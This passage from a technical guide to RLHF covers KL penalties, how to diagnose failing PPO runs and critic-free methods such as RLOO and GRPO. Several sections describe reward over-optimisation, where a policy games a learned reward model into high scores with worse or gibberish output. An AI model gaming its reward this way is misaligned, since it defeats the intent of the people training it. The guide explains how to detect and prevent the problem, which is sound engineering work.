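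The lack of progress at β = 1 is unsurprising. With a standardised reward, the rough formula above puts the best policy only half a nat from the reference model, over an answer that may be hundreds of tokens long or more. Razin and colleagues extend their result on vanishing gradients to the penalised objective, where the gradient becomes small when the score minus the penalty varies little between answers. A heavy penalty brings the policy to that point sooner.

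The decline at smaller coefficients is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the direction of the divergence, which penalises the policy for producing answers that the reference model finds unlikely but not for abandoning answers that it finds likely. Raising β did reduce the penalised divergence much more than the divergence with the two models swapped. But the formula for the best policy casts doubt on this explanation. If every correct answer gets the same reward, the best policy multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same whatever β is. The narrowing must then come at least partly from how training approaches that policy, for example from reinforcing whichever correct answers appeared in a small sample. Shah and colleagues cite GX-Chen and others, who also found the direction less important than the strength of the penalty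 and the scale of the rewards. *ARMOR* itself replaces the penalty by including a correct answer from the reference model in every group of samples, and its results kept improving for longer.

Other results on checkable tasks also favour weak penalties. *DeepSeek-V3.2* notes that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. Shah and colleagues got their best results on a code-reasoning task without one. Even β = 0.005 helped keep training stable, though, when the answers came from much older policies. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a penalty of 0.04 made GRPO's error rise during training when the only reward came at the end. That penalty measured the distance from the policy that had sampled the answers, so its role was closer to that of PPO's clipping.

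These findings do not carry over directly to RLHF, because a reward model is reliable only near the answers it was trained on, whereas a program that checks a sum is right whatever the policy outputs. When Fu and colleagues used a learned reward, a larger β improved the win rate. The best β also depends on more than the penalised objective. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) builds the penalty into a method that learns the value of each token. The method did about as well as PPO on the objective, but a language model judge preferred its answers more often.

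The KL penalty preserves the model's behaviour only on the kinds of prompts used in training. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse than GPT-3 at some standard tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They recovered much of the loss by mixing in updates on pretraining text, which did not lower labellers' preference for the answers. If a run damages abilities that its prompts don't exercise, training on text that does exercise them is a more direct remedy than a larger β.

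## Recognising a failing PPO run and finding the cause

The reward-model score keeps climbing in over-optimised PPO runs. A sudden drop suggests that PPO itself has broken down. Bugs and mismatches between programs can produce either pattern, and adjusting the reward scale or β won't fix them.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Zheng and colleagues looked for warning signs by comparing good runs with bad ones. In their plain PPO runs, the score and the training losses gave no hint of the pattern collapse. Three other measurements did change once the score and human judgement parted ways: the KL divergence from the reference model rose, the answers grew longer, and their perplexity fell. For an answer of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

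$$\mathrm{PPL}_\theta = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

A policy that has settled into a few stock phrases finds its own answers easy to predict, so their perplexity is low.

It helps to compute the perplexity of the same answers under the reference model too, because the two figures together give the KL divergence per token:

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{T} \approx \log \mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{ref}} - \log \mathrm{PPL}_\theta$$

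The divergence can therefore rise for two reasons. The policy may have become more certain about text to which the reference model still assigns ordinary probability, or it may be writing text to which the reference model assigns very low probability. The pattern collapse that Zheng and colleagues describe, with long and predictable answers, fits the first reason.

Ziegler and colleagues produced an example of the latter by training without a KL penalty. The policy's continuations received mean log-odds of about 8 from the sentiment classifier, equivalent to 99.97% positive, but they were gibberish, and the published samples are nearly identical for unrelated prompts. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied output, produced more varied gibberish with the same score. The target was 30 nats of entropy over 24 tokens, or a per-token perplexity of about 3.5. That value would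 look normal in a log, but the perplexity under the reference model would have revealed the problem immediately.

A PPO run can fail despite a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter summarisation model with four random seeds, and two of the runs ended at KL divergences of around 50 and 85 nats. GPT-3.5 preferred those policies' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces, which anyone reading a few samples would have noticed.

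PPO had optimised its objective successfully in both runs. Even after penalties of about 2.5 and 4.3 reward units at β = 0.05, the reward was higher than in the other runs. The weaker part was the reward model, which at this size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. Checking a reward model against an independent judge before starting PPO takes much less compute than finding the disagreement after a run.

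The distribution of scores can also be a warning sign. Zheng and colleagues scored answers to a fixed set of prompts throughout training. The distribution kept its shape while training was stable and developed a long tail after the collapse. They argue that prompts differ in how high their answers can reasonably score, so the best checkpoint should come before the collapse. Logging the median and the 95th percentile alongside the mean shows whether most answers are improving or a few are pulling up the average.

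Longer answers early in training are weaker evidence of trouble. Answer length and perplexity changed in much the same way at first in every PPO variant that Zheng and colleagues tried, including those that remained stable. They suspect that a bias in the reward model is the cause. A low KL divergence also isn't a sign of failure. With a KL penalty of 0.05, answer quality improved significantly while the divergence stayed close to zero.

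Adjusting PPO's clipping limits is unlikely to fix over-optimisation. In the same experiments, changing the clipping range for the probability ratio or the threshold for gradient clipping had little effect. An entropy bonus could stabilise training, but a change of only 10% in its cut-off made runs fail. A KL penalty was easier to use and worked at least as well.

### How far the policy can go before quality falls

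Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a curve to this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold reward model, which stood in for human judgement, had 6 billion parameters. The reward models trained on its labels ranged from 3 million to 3 billion, and larger ones allowed the policy to reach higher gold scores. The gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve that later work also found for direct losses, with $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence:

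$$G(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gold score is $b\,d^*$. If $u$ is the current KL divergence divided by the divergence at the peak, the constants drop out:

$$\frac{G}{G^*} = \sqrt{u}\,\Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log u\Big)$$

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the best gold improvement |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 85% |
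| Half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a checkpoint close to the best one is good enough. Stopping at a quarter of the best divergence reduces quality much less than continuing to four times it. At 7.4 times the best divergence, the policy is no better than when it started, although its reward-model score may be the highest of the run.

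The position of the curve's peak depends on $a$ and $b$, which vary with the reward model and the task, so locating it in a given run requires at least a few independent quality measurements at different divergences. The relation between score and divergence may also be less regular in other settings. Zheng and colleagues found only a weak link between the reward-model score and the square root of the KL divergence in their smaller models.

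In these experiments the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It raised the reward-model score attainable at a given divergence but not the quality, though Gao and his co-authors warned that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, call the penalty critical to stability and found that it allowed longer training. These findings are compatible, because a penalty that doesn't improve the best quality attainable at 10 nats may still determine whether a run stays near 10 nats or continues to 80.

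### When the score suddenly drops

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, recorded a different kind of failure while training OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless. They fine-tuned the model on preferred answers before PPO and used a KL penalty, but runs still collapsed. The model would suddenly refuse to answer or reply in incomplete sentences. The average answer became shorter and the reward fell sharply.

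Answer length therefore moves in opposite directions in the two failures, and an alarm triggered only by growing answers would miss this one, where answers get shorter. The two failures also respond differently to a smaller β. Between 0.3 and 0.05, Lin and colleagues got a higher final reward with a smaller β, as the theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its highest possible reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. This held across more than 20 independent runs.

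Lowering the KL penalty can help identify why a run is failing. If the final score rises while the answers get worse, the optimiser is working and the problem is the reward. If the final score falls, PPO is failing to optimise even the reward it was given.

Full fine-tuning showed the same weakness. Lin and colleagues note that LoRA, which restricts the policy by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices, could reach a higher reward because the fully trained models collapsed before their best point. The settings that best suited full fine-tuning were a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, two passes over each batch and batches of 512. Training was unstable with batches of 128 and 2,048. However, Zheng and colleagues sampled batches of 128 in all their experiments, including the stable ones, so these settings are a starting point for a search rather than safe limits.

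Lin and colleagues ran three seeds even with tuned settings, and kept the best model. A single run, whether it collapses or succeeds, is weak evidence of whether a setting works.

### A critic with the wrong values

In the training records that Lin and colleagues examined, the critic's loss rose significantly before the collapse or at the same time. A failing critic can ruin the policy, because its bad predictions produce bad advantages. But the critic's loss also rises when the policy fails first, because rewards drop below what the critic had learned to expect. A rise in the critic's loss therefore suggests that the critic is the cause only if it clearly precedes the drop in reward.

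A measure that, unlike the raw critic loss, does not depend on the reward scale is the explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}_t - V(s_t))}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}_t)}$$

which is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that is no better than predicting the average. Suppose the returns have a variance of 1 and the critic's errors a variance of 0.3. If the rewards double, these become 4 and 1.2, and the explained variance is still 0.7. A constant error doesn't affect this measure, so it is worth logging the mean error too.

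Lin and colleagues found that raising, lowering or varying the critic's learning rate during the run did not help much. Rolling back after a collapse helped more. They returned to the policy from three iterations earlier, reinitialised the critic, trained only the critic for one iteration and then resumed. Training usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations, but the policy reached a much higher reward first. The improvement is consistent with a faulty critic but doesn't prove it, because the procedure also discarded the policy's last three updates. The missing comparison is a run that restores the old policy with its old critic.

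A critic copied from the reward model may also have the wrong values from the start. The critic has to judge incomplete answers, but the reward model learned to score only complete ones and gives incomplete ones low scores. Huang and colleagues print a reward model's output at each token of one summary. It is −4.87 after the first token and stays well below zero until the last few:

| Text so far ends with | Initial critic's prediction | Next token | Advantage of that token |
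|---|---|---|---|
| "leave" | −4.63 | "me" | 4.91 |
| "me" | −3.93 | "alone" | 4.44 |
| "alone" | −1.83 | "?" | 2.46 |
| "?" | 0.24 | end marker | 0.41 |

The last column is calculated from these outputs, using the actual final score of 0.65, γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and no KL penalty. With an accurate critic, the advantages would average zero over the policy's answers. Here, all four tokens get a positive advantage only because they bring the summary closer to completion. Whitening subtracts the batch mean but leaves the difference between closing and opening tokens, so PPO could learn to finish sooner regardless of quality.

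The critic corrects such errors slowly in long answers. Many implementations train it towards its own old prediction plus the estimated advantage. With λ = 0.95, an error in the final prediction affects the target for a token 52 steps earlier with a weight of about 7%, and for a token 100 steps earlier with 0.6%. The targets for the early tokens of an 800-token answer therefore contain almost no direct information about the final score, and the predictions for those tokens can improve only after the predictions for later tokens have. Using λ = 1 for the critic's target avoids this delay, because every token's target then includes the actual score in full.

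The usual remedy for poor initial values is to pre-train the critic. Before PPO starts, the frozen policy writes answers and the critic learns to predict their returns. Zheng and colleagues trained the critic until its loss approached zero and found that this made PPO more stable. They recommend it instead of gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of a run. The loss can't reach zero if the same opening can lead to both good and bad answers, so it is sensible to stop when the explained variance levels off.

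In their experiments, however, a critic copied from the fine-tuned language model, with a random output layer, eventually gave results similar to one copied from the reward model. The choice mainly affected numerical stability early in training. Huang and colleagues copied the critic from the reward model and did not pre-train it, and their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won nearly 80% of comparisons against human summaries. Those summaries had at most 53 tokens. Critic pre-training is more likely to help when answers are long.

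### Faults that β and reward scale do not explain

PPO needs the correct probability with which the policy chose each token. Several faults make these probabilities wrong, and a check before the first update can detect most of them. At that point the policy and the reference model are identical, so the KL divergence should be zero and every probability ratio should be 1, apart from rounding.

**Dropout** switches off random parts of a network during training. Huang and colleagues disable it because it makes the log-probabilities irreproducible, which corrupts both the KL penalty and PPO's ratios. If dropout added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each token's log-ratio, about 5% of the ratios would lie outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 before the policy had changed. Over a 200-token answer, independent errors of this size would also add about 1.4 nats of noise to the KL estimate.

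**Sampling settings.** Dividing the network's outputs by a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. If only the sampler does this, its probabilities will differ from the training code's. With two possible tokens, one may have a 73% chance at temperature 1 and an 81% chance at 0.7, so its PPO ratio would start at 0.91 instead of 1. Ziegler and colleagues avoided the problem by building the temperature into the model. Excluding unlikely tokens during sampling causes a similar mismatch, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes applying the same exclusions during training.

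**Numerical mismatch.** Large runs often use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the policy. Even with the same weights, the two can compute slightly different probabilities because they round numbers or order operations differently. Suppose the log-probabilities differ by 0.02 per token, in random directions. The difference is negligible for one token, but over 2,000 tokens it adds up to about 0.9 nats, which is a factor of 2.4 in the probability of the whole answer.

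This mismatch is easy to miss because many training loops recompute the old probabilities with the training program, so the logged ratio is exactly 1 even though another distribution generated the answers. Comparing saved log-probabilities from the sampler with the trainer's reveals the mismatch. A training loop can then correct for it by weighting each token by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, up to a cap. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, small numerical differences can change which parts the token passes through. *DeepSeek-V3.2* addresses this by recording the route during sampling and reusing it in training.

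**Stale samples.** To save time, a system may train on answers from a policy that is several updates old. The ratios then start further from 1 and more of them hit the clipping limit, so part of the batch contributes no gradient. In an extreme test, Zheng and colleagues tied the old policy to the reference model, which they liken to keeping an infinitely large store of old answers. Training was more stable than they had expected and fluctuated only late in the run. Adding a KL penalty made it even more stable but produced a worse final policy. They still recommend a small store. *DeepSeek-V3.2* leaves out only answers that have a negative advantage and whose probabilities have changed too much since sampling. A KL penalty can't replace these precautions, because it measures distance only from the reference model.

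Computing an answer's log-probabilities twice in the training program and comparing them with the sampler's can separate these causes. If the two training passes differ at the same weights, dropout or some other randomness is active. If they match each other but differ from the sampler's values at identical weights, the cause is the sampling settings or a numerical mismatch. If the training and sampler values match at identical weights but not during the run, the sampler has old weights.

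**End markers and padding.** Programs fill short answers to a common length with padding tokens, which the fine-tuning loss ignores. Some set-ups use the end marker as padding. Huang and colleagues warn that the loss then ignores the real end marker too, so the model never learns to stop. The long answers can look like over-optimisation, but the reference model will also fail to stop.

The reward code must also read the score at the right token. In the summary above, reading it one token early would give 0.24 instead of 0.65, and reading it four tokens early would give −4.63. Scoring the same answers with the reward model's evaluation code and the PPO code can reveal this error. Huang and colleagues measured an average difference of 0.0005 between two ways of padding the prompt, so a difference of 0.1 between the two codes' scores would be worth investigating.

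**Sign errors.** Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write fluent text that would get the lowest ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

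KL divergence, length and perplexity might all have looked normal in that run, because the text remained natural. Scoring one obviously good and one obviously bad answer with the complete reward code before training would have exposed the error. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller stop a run, which would also catch problems that nobody thought to test for.

### Symptoms, causes and tests

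| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Score, KL divergence and length rise while perplexity falls | Over-optimisation, or answers that are longer because they are better | Have an independent judge compare answers of similar length |
| Score rises and the reference model finds the answers very unlikely | Missing penalty, or β too small for the reward scale | Recompute β times the log-ratio by hand for a few answers and compare it with the spread of scores |
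| Score drops suddenly and answers become short or incomplete | Critic failure, or policy updates that are too large | See whether explained variance or the share of clipped ratios changes first, then rerun from an earlier checkpoint, changing only the critic or only the policy's learning rate |
| Score hardly moves from the start | Penalty too heavy, or a reward that barely separates the policy's answers | Measure the spread of scores within each prompt, then try a short run with a much smaller β |
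| KL divergence above zero, or ratios away from 1, before the first update | Dropout, different sampling settings or numerical mismatch | Run the trainer twice on one batch, then compare it with the sampler at identical weights |
| Many answers reach the length limit | End marker never learned, or a reward that favours length | Check whether the reference model does the same |
| Fluent answers get steadily worse from early on | Sign error, or a reward model that disagrees with people | Score known good and bad answers through the complete reward code, then with the reward model alone |

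### Diagnosing an invented log

The following log is invented, but its numbers are consistent with one another. The run uses β = 0.02, and the reference model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt. At each checkpoint, a judge not used in training compares 200 answers with the starting model's.

| Measurement | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward-model score | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
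| KL divergence (nats per answer) | 0 | 6 | 21 | 58 |
| Average length (tokens) | 180 | 200 | 260 | 390 |
| Perplexity under the policy | 6.00 | 5.60 | 4.60 | 3.10 |
| Perplexity under the reference model | 6.00 | 5.77 | 4.98 | 3.60 |
| Critic's explained variance | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Largest trainer–sampler gap in log-probability | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Win rate | 50% | 61% | 63% | 48% |

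The cause of this failure is over-optimisation. The last checkpoint has the best score but a lower win rate than the starting model. The optimiser is not at fault, since the score minus the penalty rises from 0 to 0.78, 1.38 and 2.04. The critic's predictions improve and then hold steady, and the trainer and sampler agree, so these are not the cause either.

The answers' perplexity under the reference model also falls as training goes on, so the policy is settling into long, conventional answers rather than writing gibberish, which fits pattern collapse. Between steps 200 and 600, answer length nearly doubles and the divergence per token rises fivefold, from 0.03 to 0.15 nats. Longer answers therefore explain only a small part of the increase in total divergence.

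With 200 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the win rates at steps 200 and 400 are indistinguishable. Step 200 is the safer choice because its policy has moved less than a third as far. The judge should also compare answers of similar length, in case it favours long ones.

The log can also be used to estimate a better β. From step 200 to 400, the score rose by 0.9 while the KL divergence grew by 15 nats, a gain of 0.06 per nat. From step 400 to 600, the score rose by 1.4 over 37 nats, or 0.038 per nat. At a β of 0.05, the penalty would have outweighed the score gain in the second interval but not in the first. This is only an estimate, because a different penalty would change the policy's path as well as its stopping point, but 0.05 is a reasonable value for the next run. If that run reaches a similar divergence and its win rate still falls,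 it makes sense to work on the reward model before adjusting β again.

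## Dropping the critic: normalising rewards within a group of answers

RLOO and GRPO use reinforcement learning without a critic. For each prompt, the policy generates several answers and the reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage depends on how its score compares with the group's average, which serves as the baseline. Since all the answers share a prompt, subtracting this average removes the prompt's reward offset exactly. GRPO also removes the reward scale, which causes other problems.

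### RLOO

RLOO stands for REINFORCE leave-one-out. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied it to RLHF. It compares each of $k$ answers with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j, \qquad R_i = r(x,y_i) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The gradient is the average of $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over the group of $k$ answers. The KL penalty is part of the reward, as in PPO. Leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient unbiased, and the resulting advantage $A_i$ is $k/(k-1)$ times the difference between the answer's reward and the group mean.

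Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF doesn't need PPO's critic, its clipping or its treatment of each token as a separate action. A critic reduces noise but introduces bias, and a fine-tuned language model starts with little noise because, in most steps, about 60% of the probability is on a single token and over 90% is on the top 16. In PPO runs on Llama-7B, the reward rose steadily as λ increased from 0 to 1, so relying less on the critic's predictions worked better. Clipping affected under 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off made no meaningful difference. The reward model scores only complete answers, so RLOO treats the whole answer as one action.

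GPT-4 compared the trained policies' outputs with reference answers on Reddit summaries and on a set of helpful and harmless dialogues. The win rates were:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
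| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

However, the PPO baseline looks weak. On dialogue with Llama, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, while those of four-answer RLOO averaged 61, which suggests that PPO had learned to stop early. PPO also did better in the summarisation runs of Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, which used a Pythia model of the same size but a different judge. The experiment shows that a much simpler method can work well, but it is weaker evidence that the method would beat a well-tuned PPO run.

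### GRPO

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which makes a narrower case against PPO. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and a score that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO therefore drops the critic but keeps PPO's probability ratios and clipping. For a group of $G$ answers, it computes

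$$A_i = \frac{r(x,y_i) - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and gives this advantage to every token of answer $i$. The KL penalty is in the loss.

With 64 answers per question and β = 0.04, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. These figures compare the model before and after GRPO training, so they don't show how PPO would have done. DeepSeek later used GRPO for a general-purpose model too (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

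### When a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 2

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ multiplies RLOO's advantages by $c$ if β changes in proportion. It leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged whatever happens to β. This spares the user from having to set a reward scale, but GRPO does the rescaling separately for each prompt, so it also erases real differences between prompts. Suppose a reward model scores four answers to each of two prompts, and ignore the KL penalty for now:

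| Scores | Standard deviation | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.00, 7.01, 6.99, 7.00 | 0.007 | 0, 0.013, −0.013, 0 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |
| 7, 9, 5, 7 | 1.41 | 0, 2.67, −2.67, 0 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the best answer to the worst 50.5% of the time in the top row and 98% of the time in the bottom row, but GRPO pushes the policy equally hard in both cases. Some code divides by the sample standard deviation, with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which gives ±1.22 instead of ±1.41 in both rows. Implementations also add a constant such as $10^{-6}$ to the denominator to prevent division by zero, but it is far too small to matter here.

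Amplifying a small reward difference is useful when the difference is intentional. Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly by adjusting an existing length penalty according to each passage's role in the reasoning. The penalty was at most 0.1 and the adjustment at most 10% of it, so no raw reward changed by more than about 0.01. Group normalisation then determined how much that change affected training.

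In this set-up, suppose all four answers to a prompt are correct and would otherwise have equal rewards at some token. Raising one reward by 0.01 gives that answer an advantage of 1.5 and the others −0.5. If two answers are correct and two are wrong, the same change moves the advantage by only about 0.01. The trained model's answers were 3.1% shorter than the baseline's, with almost the same accuracy. The baseline used the same normalisation, so the result doesn't isolate its effect, but it shows that raw reward differences are a poor guide to the strength of the training signal. Normalisation would amplify a reward model's error of 0.01 as much as this deliberate change.

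### A different effective β for every prompt

Dividing the score but not the KL penalty by a standard deviation $s$ changes the KL coefficient from β to $\beta s$ relative to the raw score, as happens when PPO whitens the score before subtracting the penalty. GRPO uses a different $s$ for each prompt, so the effective coefficient also varies by prompt. At β = 0.04, it is 0.057 for the prompt with clearly different answers and 0.00028 for the prompt with nearly equal ones. The penalty is therefore 200 times weaker when the reward model barely distinguishes between the answers, which is when it would make most sense to keep the reference model's preferences.

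A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, set β = 0.04, and assume very large groups, so that the group statistics match the policy's true probabilities. Training settles where the pull of the score balances the pull of the penalty. The better answer then ends up with this probability:

| Difference in score | Without dividing by the standard deviation | With the division |
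|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.96% |
| 0.01 | 56% | 99.96% |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the reward difference irrelevant. The standard deviation also shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, which weakens the penalty further. Small groups limit this effect in practice, because when a group contains only one of the two answers, the advantage is zero and only the penalty affects the update.

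RLOO avoids the problem because β sets the same trade-off between score and penalty for every prompt. Moving GRPO's penalty into the reward before normalisation would also restore the balance, but it would still give too much weight to groups of nearly tied answers. Near the best policy, the score minus the penalty is almost the same for every answer, so dividing by the group's standard deviation would mostly amplify noise.

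### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the nearly tied group are then ±0.01. For the same rewards, Dr. GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$.

The paper objects to the division because it gives questions different weights according to their difficulty. When answers are either right or wrong and a share $p$ of them is right, the standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for such rewards the size of the training update with the division is exactly $s$. Without the division, the size is $s^2$. A third method, DAPO, discards groups where $s$ is zero because every answer received the same reward.

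GRPO gives prompts with lopsided results, such as seven right answers and one wrong, more weight than Dr. GRPO does, but still less than evenly split ones. *What Broke & Why* overstates this bias in claiming that GRPO gives lopsided prompts the most emphasis and nearly ignores evenly split ones. In the seven-to-one group, the wrong answer gets a large advantage, −2.65, but the right ones get only 0.38 each. The group's update is 66% as large as an evenly split group's with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and 44% as large without it.

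With a reward model the distortion can be much worse, because the standard deviation can be arbitrarily small without being zero. DAPO's filter wouldn't remove the group with scores around 7.00 either, since those scores aren't identical. A minimum value for the denominator would work better.

Dropping the division means the reward scale once again affects the learning rate and the strength of the penalty. This problem is easy to handle with right-or-wrong rewards, whose scale is known. With a reward model, dividing by one fixed standard deviation works as it does for PPO and preserves the differences between prompts.

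*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also identifies a bias towards long wrong answers. GRPO averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer is penalised a tenth as much as it would be in a 100-token answer. Among correct answers, the same averaging favours short ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. The paper suggests that this bias may partly explain why answers grew longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Several open-source PPO implementations average in the same way, so longer answers are not necessarily a result of dropping the critic.

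### One standard deviation for the whole batch

*REINFORCE++* (2025) divides by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. In a batch of 1,024 answers, for example, one answer barely affects this standard deviation, so it acts almost like a constant. For the eight scores in the table above, subtracting each group's mean and then dividing by the common standard deviation of 1.00 gives largest advantages of 0.01 and 2.00, so the 200-fold difference between the prompts remains.

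*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes two versions. The basic version needs only one answer per prompt, includes the KL penalty in the reward and normalises over the batch. This preserves the balance between score and penalty, but offsets that differ between prompts remain in the advantages. The other version removes those offsets by subtracting the group mean first, which makes it the better choice for a reward model. If the KL penalty is a separate loss term, the effective β is the same for every prompt in a batch, though it can still drift as the batch's standard deviation changes.

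GRPO's prompt-level normalisation is theoretically biased because its denominator depends on the answer being evaluated. The survey also describes RLOO's normalisation as biased, but this is incorrect because RLOO's baseline leaves that answer out.

### Several rewards at once

Many runs add up several rewards, for example for correctness, format and length. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, points out that if GRPO normalises the sum, the reward with the largest spread dominates. When rewards conflict, the sums can also be nearly equal, and normalising them magnifies small differences. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for detail and 4.01, 3, 2 and 1 for brevity. The sums are 5.01, 5, 5 and 5. GRPO gives the first answer an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, although the sums differ by at most 0.01.

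*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_{m} w_m\, \frac{r_{m,i} - \mu_m}{s_m + \varepsilon}$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight of reward $m$, and $\mu_m$ and $s_m$ are its mean and standard deviation within the group. GDPO then normalises the totals over the batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the advantages. In the example, with equal weights, every total is smaller than 0.004 before that step. The totals stay small afterwards if other prompts in the batch have clearer differences.

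Normalising each reward separately also preserves distinctions that are lost when their sum is normalised. If one of two answers earns both of two rewards and the other earns neither, GRPO's advantages are ±1. They are also ±1 if the better answer earns only one reward. Before the batch step, GDPO gives ±2 in the first case and ±1 in the second. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO cannot distinguish different trade-offs with the same total. *GDPO* counts the distinct advantage values each method produces and finds many more with separate normalisation, though having more distinct values doesn't in itself make the policy better.

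GDPO still divides by group standard deviations, so it can turn noise in any single reward into a full-size signal. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) states that the constant ε stabilises a reward that is nearly constant within a group. That works when every answer gets the same reward, such as a format reward of 1, or when the variation is small compared with ε. A typical ε of $10^{-6}$ wouldn't help with differences of 0.01.

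### Are critic-free methods more stable?

Unlike Ahmadian and colleagues, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found methods without a critic less stable than PPO in their experiments, mostly on the 9-billion-parameter model GLM4-9B. They stabilised GRPO by multiplying negative rewards, after group normalisation, by a constant below 1. This weakens the push away from poor answers, but the advantages no longer average zero. With a constant of 0.5, the advantages 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0 would average 0.18, so training would slightly reinforce whatever the policy wrote.

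Even with this adjustment, GRPO's reward rose less steadily than PPO's, and the policy moved further from the reference model and wrote longer answers. Final quality was nearly the same. Averaged over five benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and knowledge, the scores were:

| Answers per prompt | Reward model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |
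| 16 | 9 billion parameters | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 32 billion parameters | 53.6 | 53.9 |

PPO also used group-normalised rewards here, so the normalisation alone can't explain why GRPO was less stable. The critic may have made PPO more stable, but the methods also differed in that PPO didn't use the adjustment for negative rewards and may have handled the KL penalty differently. Hou and colleagues recommend four or eight answers per prompt. They found that PPO gained most from going from one to four and little from going beyond eight, and that with 16 its score on a test of general helpfulness fell sharply.

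RLOO can also drift when the KL penalty is weak. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with RLOO's advantages and PPO's clipped objective, using two answers per prompt. The share of clipped updates and the answer length both grew during training, especially with a weak KL penalty or none. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 3.5% to 18.2%, but after adjusting for length it rose only from 5.2% to 7.3%. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 59.6% to 47.0%.

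They compared this with an objective that replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty on the probability ratio $\rho$:

$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho - 1)^2$$

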